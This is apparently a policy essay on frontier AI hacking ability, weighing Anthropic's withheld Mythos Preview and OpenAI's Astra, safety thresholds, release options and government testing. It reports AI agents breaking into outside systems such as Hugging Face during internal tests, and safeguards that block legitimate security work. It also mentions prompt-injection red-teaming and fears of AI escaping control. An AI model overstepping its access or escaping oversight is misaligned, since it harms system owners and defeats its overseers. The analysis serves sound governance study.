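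Two measurements would reveal such a rise without anyone having to identify the model. If strong models are spreading among attackers, the monthly count of zero-days used in attacks should rise, and the time between a patch's release and the first attack on people who haven't installed it should fall. The zero-day count would also rise if defenders used AI to detect more attacks.

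## Weighing what researchers and board members say about the jump

In April, few people outside Anthropic had used Mythos Preview, so boards, journalists and officials had to rely heavily on the opinions of people who seemed well informed. Some of those people saw a sudden jump in ability that called for holding the model back. Others saw fast progress that had been building for months, a real advance that Anthropic had presented in a self-serving way, or just hype. Several hold two of these views at once, but the views conflict less than they seem to because they are often about different skills.

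### A break that calls for holding back

Kemba Walden (2026), a former acting US national cyber director, took the most alarmed view in *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*. Her background gives her opinion on the country's readiness weight, but the title's claim that Mythos "can hack nearly anything" goes beyond the evidence of that month. AISI had shown only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

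Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, made a more careful case in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Mythos and National Power*. He called Mythos Preview by far the best automated system for finding and exploiting flaws, and thought that releasing it to everyone would clearly help attackers at first. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, explained why in the same interview. Success in hacking usually depends on a race between attackers who know about a flaw and defenders who have to find it, fix it and get the fix to everyone. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attackers have less to do. The podcast disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

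In August, OpenAI similarly concluded, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its own model, Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but weakened that promise in February.

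Someone who sees a break can still support releasing most of a model to the public. When OpenAI released Astra four weeks later, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap in capability", according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that week that nobody fully understood the consequences of such capable AI. OpenAI still released Astra to everyone and held back only the advanced security work.

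### Progress that people could see coming

Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security company Corridor and a lecturer at Stanford, thinks the big change came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview. In KQED's radio interview *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), he said that around then models matched or slightly surpassed the best human researchers at finding flaws. His example was a 23-year-old flaw that an Opus model had found in the Linux kernel. American, Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies would all have looked at that part of the code, and Stamos inferred that they had all missed the flaw. He can't really know that, since an agency that had found it would have kept quiet. But hundreds of engineers had read the code without reporting anything.

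Buchanan praised Mythos Preview but thought society had perhaps already crossed the line with Opus 4.6 early in 2026, when Anthropic used it to find 500 high-severity flaws. In the same April webinar, David Brauchler of NCC Group called Mythos Preview "an evolution, not a revolution", while his colleague Andy Davis called it a "genuine step change". They can both be right, because Brauchler was placing the model in a long history of AI-assisted hacking and expected rivals to match it soon, while Davis meant that it might be the first to do the work well on a large scale.

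Stamos and Buchanan gave examples of finding vulnerabilities, but Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting them. Judging by his remarks, Stamos had not used the model, but he allowed for such a lead, saying that if the model really was that much better than Opus, a new era had begun.

Stamos and Buchanan named their dates after the April announcement, so the dates don't show that either of them saw the turning point coming. OpenAI's warning from late 2025 is better evidence of foresight. The company wrote that it was already planning as though each new model could reach its High level. That forecast could have failed, but it came true within about two months, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The warning didn't cover how large any single step would be.

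### A real advance and a sales pitch

Tapestry Networks, a firm that brings company directors together, discussed the new models with directors and executives from around the world. In the firm's *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (July 2026), one unnamed participant described Mythos as partly "the best marketing of the year", partly a real step change, and certainly a useful wake-up call. Another called it "both hype and truth" and suspected that Anthropic had restricted the model as much for lack of computing power as out of caution.

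The suspicion is reasonable, because a developer that can't serve everyone loses few sales by restricting access. Mythos Preview was expensive, and Buchanan believed it needed a huge amount of computing power. Another participant in the discussions said that even companies with access could not afford to run it all the time.

But in June Anthropic kept the limits on hacking in Fable 5, the public version of the same model as Mythos 5. Answering a request takes about as much computing power whoever sends it, so by then the limits must have had a purpose other than saving computing power. The shortage may still explain much of the delay between April and June, when the public could not use the model at all.

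People who think the announcement was mostly hype see it as an advertisement. They point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that customers could not check its claims because they could not use the model. The usual reply is that companies selling to businesses don't normally advertise a product by calling it dangerous, and that keeping it off the market costs money. Neither argument establishes how good the model was, and a company can have commercial reasons for making claims that are true.

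The exploitation results are enough to reject the claim that there was no real advance, because AISI and the benchmark makers measured much of that advance themselves. The evidence fits quite well with the milder claim that the publicity made finding old bugs sound newer than it was.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for its position, since it had its own security models to sell. In an April action plan, it argued against both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest hacking abilities to a few selected organisations, and called for broad access with controls. This was an implicit criticism of Anthropic's approach. Each company recommended the kind of access it was already offering. By November, OpenAI hoped to make cybersecurity a bigger business than programming, according to the title of The Information's *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*.

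The rivals do agree on the need for more defence. Both signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, along with Google, Stamos's employer Corridor, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and banks such as Citi. Agreement between competitors is stronger evidence of a danger than one company's word. But most of the signatories either sell protection or badly need other people to improve theirs, so signatures beyond the first ten or so add very little evidence.

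### What OpenAI's safety committee has said

The people with the most authority over a release have said little about it in public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members, can stop the company from releasing a model. In an Associated Press interview that SecurityWeek carried in November 2025, its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the committee looked at "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from existential dangers to the everyday problems of widely used products.

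Kolter later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, he told the court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had asked for more information many other times. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but not that it requested the delays because of hacking, since companies delay models for many reasons.

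The committee had the final say on Astra, so the September release shows that it did not block the model, but its reasoning is harder to find out. A week after the release, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and the company did not answer questions about his position, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. Directors often have to keep such discussions confidential, so his silence doesn't show whether he was satisfied or worried.

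Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells software to protect them. *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 Latent Space interview, describes how Gray Swan tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The test examined whether outsiders could hijack the model with hidden instructions, not how well the model could hack. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, therefore has a stake in a firm that works for OpenAI's main competitor and earns more when companies worry about AI security. This is a conflict of interest, but the same work has also taught him far more about testing models than most directors know.

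Another member, the retired general Paul Nakasone, once led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, so his opinion on hacking would be especially interesting. His public statement on joining the board, in Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), was about making artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial in general terms, and he made it almost two years before Mythos Preview. Fortune (2025) listed him among the committee's four members, but we can't infer from his membership what he thinks of any particular release.

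Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the committee six days after Astra came out. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and described these figures as rough subjective beliefs. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

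Christiano was worried about AI that automates AI research and then escapes human control, so his statement is not a verdict on giving hacking models to selected defenders. Such trusted access does little about his concern, since a company can lose control of a model it has never released. His statement also gives outsiders a useful standard, which is to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

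Anthropic's outside directors and the trustees who help choose its board have said even less on the record. The company's announcements state its position but don't show whether any director argued for a wider release or a longer wait.

### What directors of other companies say

Most company directors don't decide whether a model comes out, but their companies run on the software that it can attack. Their opinions are therefore better evidence about whether defenders can use a head start than about how large the jump was.

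In *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Zukis and Webb welcomed the restricted release because it temporarily shifts the balance towards defenders. They compared the model to better medical scans, which found many diseases earlier but also led to overdiagnosis, needless procedures and overloaded clinics until hospitals learned to decide which findings mattered. Similarly, a company that receives thousands of bug reports but can't rank and fix them is hardly any safer.

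They also cited Verizon's 2025 data breach report, which found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with abused login details. If these proportions still hold, perfect patching would block the initial entry in only about one in five breaches, and some of those attackers would try stolen passwords instead.

McManus and Pollard (2026) wrote *What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom* for the magazine of the National Association of Corporate Directors. They rejected both predictions of apocalypse and the idea that Mythos was an ordinary product announcement. They gave boards ten questions to ask management, on topics including old code, patching speed, suppliers, insurance gaps and directors' own legal liability. Asking these questions is sensible under any view of the jump. But they also told directors that Mythos "is not a hacking tool" but a system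 for discovering vulnerabilities. This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence shows, since the model's clearest advance was in writing exploits. A board that believed them might put too little effort into installing patches quickly, which is the main protection against someone who can turn a published fix into an attack. Pollard is a partner at Control Risks, a consultancy that advises on digital risk and helps to fund the association.

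The participants in Tapestry Networks' discussions had more varied experience. One said a friend's organisation had supposedly pointed Mythos at its own website and seen it break in within ten minutes, but added that the model doesn't work that way. Another said writing an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw had taken about a day earlier in 2026 and now took about an hour. Participants disagreed about restricting access to models. One thought society should know who is running such powerful models. Others doubted that restricting one model would achieve much while similar ones were available, and some leaders outside the United States worried about depending on American companies that could cut them off.

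### From a reading to a release policy

Each interpretation of the jump favours some release policies, but it leaves more of them open than its supporters tend to assume.

| Reading | Release policy that follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A break from the trend | Hold back the hacking abilities, or give them to defenders first, until safeguards and urgent repairs are ready | Keeping the model from defenders, or blocking its harmless uses |
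| Fast progress that was foreseeable | Run a permanent programme for defenders, with tests and thresholds ready before each model | Releasing everything because nobody should be surprised |
| A real advance in the seller's interest | Restrict access if outside tests support it, and publish the reasons for choosing the first users | Ignoring the danger because the company profits from it |
| Hype | Release the model normally, with the usual safeguards | Ignoring the serious flaws that older public models can find |

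Brauchler's expectation that rivals will catch up quickly can support arguments both for and against restricting a model. If others will have the same ability in three months, restricting one model protects people for only three months. But the short window is also a reason to give the model to defenders today instead of waiting for a perfect programme. The choice depends on how much defenders can repair in that time and what everyone else loses by waiting.

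When OpenAI expanded access to its Cyber models in August, The Next Web pointed out that the company's framework governs how capable a model may be, but not who may use it. Two developers could therefore agree that a model is at the High level and still give access to quite different groups of users.

### Early access without a break in the trend

Even if the sceptics are right that Mythos Preview was exactly on trend, defenders would still benefit from having it first if it could find or exploit flaws that matter and attackers had nothing as good. An on-trend model can meet both conditions.

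OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It argued that models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days, which made them useful for both defence and attack. It did not claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had broken a trend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, after Astra, makes a similar argument about a "defender's window", the company's name for the head start. That argument would apply equally to a model that showed no jump.

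A break mainly affects how long the head start lasts. In April, Stamos estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. He considered them the main danger, because criminals who use a company's model instead leave records that the police can obtain. If the closed models were on trend and progress continues at the old pace, a rough estimate is

head start = open-weight delay + lead over the trend

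If Mythos Preview has no lead, open-weight models would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. If it has the seven-month lead on exploitation that Epoch AI estimates, they would match it between May and November 2027. There is a head start in both cases, but it could end much sooner if an attacker steals a restricted model or gets around the safeguards on a public one, or if open-weight developers copy whatever caused the jump. One participant in Tapestry Networks' discussions advised planning for widespread availability by the end of 2026, which is near the early end of these estimates.

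Early access can also fail when defenders can't use the extra time to patch their systems. Sulmeyer pointed out that Chrome eventually forces a restart to install a patch, but that some old software no longer has a maker to write one. Buchanan added that the systems behind critical infrastructure may have to run for months or years without interruption. A six-month head start is plenty for a browser, but a power plant whose next maintenance stop is ten months away will still be exposed when it ends, even if the model found the flaw on the first day.

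For this reason, Sulmeyer proposed judging Project Glasswing after six months by whether its members had patched 10,000 or so serious vulnerabilities and whether this had made intruders' work noticeably harder. Anthropic later reported that more than 10,000 flaws had been found, but this does not meet his test because the flaws must also be patched. A developer that wants credit for a head start should publish how many users have installed the fixes, although that is much harder to count.

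### Discounting interested testimony

Almost everyone who knows a restricted model well has a reason to praise it, fear it or sell protection from it, so ignoring them all would leave only people who have never used it. It is better to ask what each speaker has seen, what they gain if others believe them, and whether anything could show that they were wrong.

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of odds,

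new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is a real break. The developer would announce a break 90% of the time if there were one, but also 60% of the time if there weren't, because the announcement attracts customers. The announcement therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the reader should now be 60% confident. Suppose instead that the developer makes an admission that hurts it, which the reader also thought 50% likely to be true. If the developer would make that admission half the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false, the odds rise tenfold, and the reader should be about 91% confident. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they show why a statement that hurts the speaker should move a reader more than one that helps the speaker.

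OpenAI's announcement that Astra might be at the Critical level was costly, since it slowed a valuable product. It was also flattering, because it told customers that the model was extremely powerful. It therefore deserves more weight than a launch-day boast but less than a confession. Here are some other claims, judged in the same way:

| Claim | What the speaker had seen | What the speaker gains | What could show it to be false |
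|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is too dangerous for general release | The model and all the internal tests | Prestige, and an excuse for any shortage of computing power | Outside tests of the version that partners received |
| Stamos: open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind | Public models and his own security work | His company sells security | Testing open-weight models on the same tasks through April 2027 |
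| Tapestry Networks participant: Mythos is about 20% better than its predecessor at finding and attacking flaws | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing, until someone names the test |
| Tapestry Networks participant: OpenAI's 5.5 cyber model is far better at attacks than Mythos | Unknown | Unknown | Running both on the same tasks with filters off |

A board can't use the 20% figure without knowing which test it came from, even if sounding modest and precise makes it easy to believe. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and on AISI's corporate network it completed 38% more steps on average. Some other test may well give 20%.

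The claim about OpenAI's model is probably based on how rarely it refuses rather than how capable it is, since the first GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. A model that refuses less can still be more useful to a criminal, so the warning has some value even if the comparison is wrong.

Opinions that rely on the same source should count as one piece of evidence. Zukis and Webb quoted Anthropic's announcement to explain what was at stake, and McManus and Pollard relied on a count of more than 2,000 critical flaws in seven weeks without describing any check of their own. If Anthropic had exaggerated, both articles would have repeated the exaggeration in good faith. A board that reads five such articles learns a lot about how to prepare, but gets little more evidence about the model than it would from the original announcement. A report from one maintainer who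 has run both an older model and the new one on their own code would add more evidence than those articles do.

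## Turning a test result into a release decision

Before a test result can guide a release decision, someone has to judge how much hacking ability is too much for an ordinary release, and what the developer must do about it. A company can set these rules in writing before it has the model, as OpenAI did, or decide once the model exists, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Surprisingly, OpenAI released a model to the public two days after announcing that the model had reached the highest level in its written rules, while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though it had crossed no written threshold for hacking.

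### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the levels that the company later applied to Astra and sets out the duties that begin at each one. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack that ruins one company would fall far short of that.

| | High | Critical |
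|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits, at all levels of severity, in many hardened and critical real systems without human help; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
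| Main worry | Many more attacks of the kinds that already exist | A catastrophe caused by a single person or group, for instance through military or industrial systems |
| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
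| Duties before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from misuse | The same test, applied to a greater danger |

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For these it can set an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests a model may have reached a given capability level. Experts can then run more expensive tests, and OpenAI bases its final finding on all the evidence. Astra's system card gives several indicative thresholds for biology. On a test that involved predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, the threshold was 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528. The card gives no comparable threshold for Critical in the hacking tests, so that finding depended more on judgement.

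To show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough, OpenAI can argue that users can't get the model to help with an attack, that monitors will stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Limiting access to trusted users therefore itself counts as a safeguard under the framework, and a model can meet the requirement for a small group of users but not for the public.

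### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for hacking, so no score on ExploitBench or AISI's ranges would trigger a duty under the policy. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability and publishes results, and it can choose to hold a model back. But outsiders can't point to a written threshold for hacking and ask why the company ignored it.

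Both companies also have separate documents for legal purposes, which set a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, has three tiers for hacking, and the upper two largely repeat High and Critical.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google uses tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches it.

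Google's definition is about how much the model helps people, while OpenAI's is mostly about what the model can automate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. Google's definition covers that case but is harder to test, because a proper measurement would compare attackers who have the model with similar attackers who don't.

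### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to management. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group can't veto or stall a release.

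The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These are strong powers, but management's decision stands unless the directors use them.

At Anthropic, the role that OpenAI gives its management belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and approve the development and release plans that depend on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

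The board and the trust must give their own approval if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its model adds little to the dangers rivals already create. This is the most convenient argument for a hacking model, because some rival will nearly always be a few months behind. But the approval rule applies to Anthropic's regular risk reports, which don't have to cover hacking.

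OpenAI responds to the same argument by setting conditions. If a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's management would decide whether the company had met them.

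### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | The evidence was still preliminary | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
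| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced that advanced security work would start with a small group of testers |
| 3 September | The same | Released Astra to the public with its advanced hacking functions restricted |

The threshold caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also had to secure its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks for that reason. The possible Critical rating added further restrictions, and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

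The evidence for the rating is uneven. The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence on the first Critical condition, since that benchmark uses known flaws and Astra remembered at least one of them. The fresh set of 20 flaws is more useful, mainly because Astra discovered two zero-days while working on it, which the test did not require. OpenAI reported that Astra used them in an exploit chain.

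The tests run by OpenAI's experts match the threshold's wording most closely. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no hints. Astra's browser exploit chain ran commands on the computer that opened a malicious file. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and go from an ordinary user's account to full control. People intervened once in the browser test, when they moved Astra from the weaker first target to the official release.

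A browser and an operating system are too few to count as "many" systems, but other results cover more software. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to that in its internal systems, nearly all of them involving zero-days. Astra solved ten, and its predecessor, Sol, solved one. Irregular found that Astra could exploit new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. A careful reader could place Astra slightly above or slightly below the threshold. OpenAI was right to choose the more cautious reading, because tests of this kind show the least a model can do.

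There is less evidence for the second condition, on new kinds of attack, but either condition is enough. A simple cut-off score would not have settled the matter, because whether Astra reached it would have depended on the benchmark. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Under the Critical rating, OpenAI could release Astra only if it showed that its safeguards would prevent the worst outcomes, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of power or industrial systems, or a break-in at financial institutions that caused billions in losses. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and management concluded that the safeguards, including stronger refusals and monitoring, were sufficient. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such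 as reviewing code, but not for creating exploits.

The rule on development is harder to reconcile with what happened. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 18 August, the company had a model that might be Critical, was still promising the update, and was continuing some of Astra's training and testing under stricter controls.

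OpenAI could reasonably reply that those controls were the new standard and that it did not rate Astra Critical until September. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule out that it is. If that practice applied here, the duty to stop began on 7 August. OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably and paused parts of it, but did not halt it.

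### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic had signs early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Further tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic then decided to offer the model only to a small number of partners, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

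Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. The company had judged the model's catastrophic risks under the policy to be low, so it could have put the model on general sale in April without breaking its written rules.

This is a good argument for leaving room for judgement, since rules written in advance will miss some dangers. But Anthropic could also have released the model without breaking any promise, and no rule specified what would have to change before a public release. A written threshold works better as a minimum, with the company free to be more cautious. Anthropic has that freedom, and has been clearer about this in its policy since April, but it has no written minimum for hacking.

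### What a developer can do with a dangerous model

A general release with safeguards reaches the most defenders, including small companies and volunteer maintainers whom nobody would think to put on a list for restricted access. It also lets the developer learn from real use. The critique of OpenAI's framework considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. That seems right for most crime, but it is less reassuring for a self-spreading attack, because one finished exploit may be enough and the attacker would still have it after the model was withdrawn.

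Restricting functions keeps most of these benefits, since few customers need to write exploits. But security work is hard to separate from ordinary programming, so filters also block harmless requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

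A developer that releases a model only to selected users can remove the filters and rely on its knowledge of who the users are. Whether this is safer than a general release depends on the vetting. Suppose that 100 million people use a public model, one in 100,000 tries to build a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of those attempts. Ten attacks succeed. Now suppose that 10,000 vetted people use the model without filters. If one in 10,000 is malicious or has lost control of an account, one attack succeeds. If the share is one in 1,000, ten succeed, as many as with the public release, even though the public has no access to the model. These figures are invented, and real vetting may do much better or worse.

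Keeping the model for internal use avoids the problem of malicious customers. The developer can still search important software for vulnerabilities and report them, as OpenAI did when it ran GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel before releasing the model. But someone could still steal the model, and it might cause harm on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test. Outside researchers also can't study the model, and the developer alone chooses whose software to repair.

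Stopping further training is the only option that prevents the next version from being more dangerous. It gives the developer time to repair its monitoring and containment, which is how OpenAI used its two-week pause. But the developer still has to choose one of the other options for the model that already exists.

Anthropic's main objection to promising a pause is that other companies might continue, and the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This objection has some force against a long pause by one company, but it is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to fix a known problem. A short delay gives rivals little advantage and could prevent an accident that sets everyone back.

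Developers can combine these options. OpenAI restricted Astra's functions for the public, gave the advanced ones to selected testers, and held back some training of its successors. When the evidence is uncertain, there is a good case for starting with narrow access, because a developer can widen access later but can't take back an exploit someone has already built. But defenders without access remain exposed while they wait.

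### The developer marks its own exam

OpenAI defined the Critical level, chose most of the tests and decided whether Astra had passed while it was preparing to sell the model. Its framework provides for outside testing only where the company thinks it is warranted and feasible. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model over the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

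OpenAI doesn't seem to have rated Astra too leniently. The outside tester saw no success against fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's own experts reported some, and the company gave the model the most severe rating available. The objection about leniency has more force against the next decision, that the safeguards were good enough. The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimise", and according to the critique of the framework, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report but understandably withheld details that might help attackers. So although outsiders can rerun a benchmark, they can't fully check the judgement that mattered most for the release.

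Developers also make honest mistakes. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so had not been monitoring it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. Outside examiners would help with both bias and error if they had the right version of the model and enough time. OpenAI has asked for stronger public institutions to carry out such tests.

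### A yes-or-no line on a gradual rise

Small measurement errors can have large consequences because ability increases gradually, but a model either reaches a threshold or doesn't. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 and a model's measured score varies around its true ability with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model with a true ability of 78 would appear to reach the threshold about 31% of the time, and one with a true ability of 82 would appear to miss it just as often. The two models are almost equally dangerous, but the developer could have very different duties for each.

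Treating "cannot rule out" as a crossing makes the second kind of mistake rarer. In this example, a model whose true ability is exactly 80 would score below 73.4 only 5% of the time, so a cautious developer would apply the safeguards to any model scoring above 73.4. This would also restrict some models that are safely below the line.

Preparing safeguards early also helps. Under its framework, OpenAI starts when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It had some practice at this in biology. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned of rising biological risk in June 2025 and rated its ChatGPT Agent High in July.

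Anthropic has moved from yes-or-no findings towards overall risk assessments. These suit a gradual rise better but give outsiders less to check. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds now required more subjective judgement than it would like. Replacing a threshold with a broader argument about risk doesn't remove the need for that judgement.

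OpenAI's scale also stops at Critical, which Astra reached in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November. The scale cannot show whether a later model is even more dangerous, so the company has to compare the safeguards of each model at that level with the model's actual abilities.

### Rules that change as models approach them

The most serious objection to voluntary thresholds is that a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026, the day staff first got an early version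 of Mythos Preview.

The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to make room for the model, though it does look bad. A comprehensive rewrite takes time, and Anthropic then restricted Mythos Preview more than the new policy required. But the change did weaken what the company had promised. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model unilaterally only if the company has a clear lead over competitors and the model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Even a very large lead in hacking would not trigger that commitment.

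Anthropic published four more versions by July, including a change in May to the threshold for help with biological weapons. The Mythos Preview system card had acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, the model and many others already gave "significant help" to people developing new biological weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind, a model that could stand in for a world-leading expert, so it changed the threshold to match. The new wording is clearer and probably better, but a company that wanted to avoid its obligations could have given the same explanation.

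OpenAI has presented its framework as open to revision since the first version, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version dropped the Low and Medium levels and moved political persuasion to other policies. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had good reason to change the framework again, because its main duties focused on release and the accident happened during testing. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

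Outsiders can judge a revision partly by who approved it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. OpenAI's advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and management decides, but the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's procedure is stronger because the directors have to agree before the change takes effect.

It also helps if the company applies the old rule to the model that prompted the change and publishes the result. OpenAI did this with the definition of Critical, applying it to Astra without softening it, but had made less progress on the duties that should follow. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of large training runs before continuing them. The company was still working on the framework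 that would make this a rule.

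## Bringing governments into the decision

A developer that writes its own rules and runs most of the tests needs an outside judge, and a government is the obvious candidate. Governments have information that companies lack. For instance, an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state already has exploits for an industrial controller. That affects how much danger a model that can write similar exploits would add. A government can also make a developer's rivals follow the same rules.

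In 2026, the US government tested several models before release, opposed giving more companies access to one, forced Anthropic to switch off two others and asked OpenAI to delay a launch. No law written for AI models governed any of these steps, so officials and companies mostly improvised the procedure.

### Tests before release

In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. According to NIST, CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024 and have renegotiated them, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

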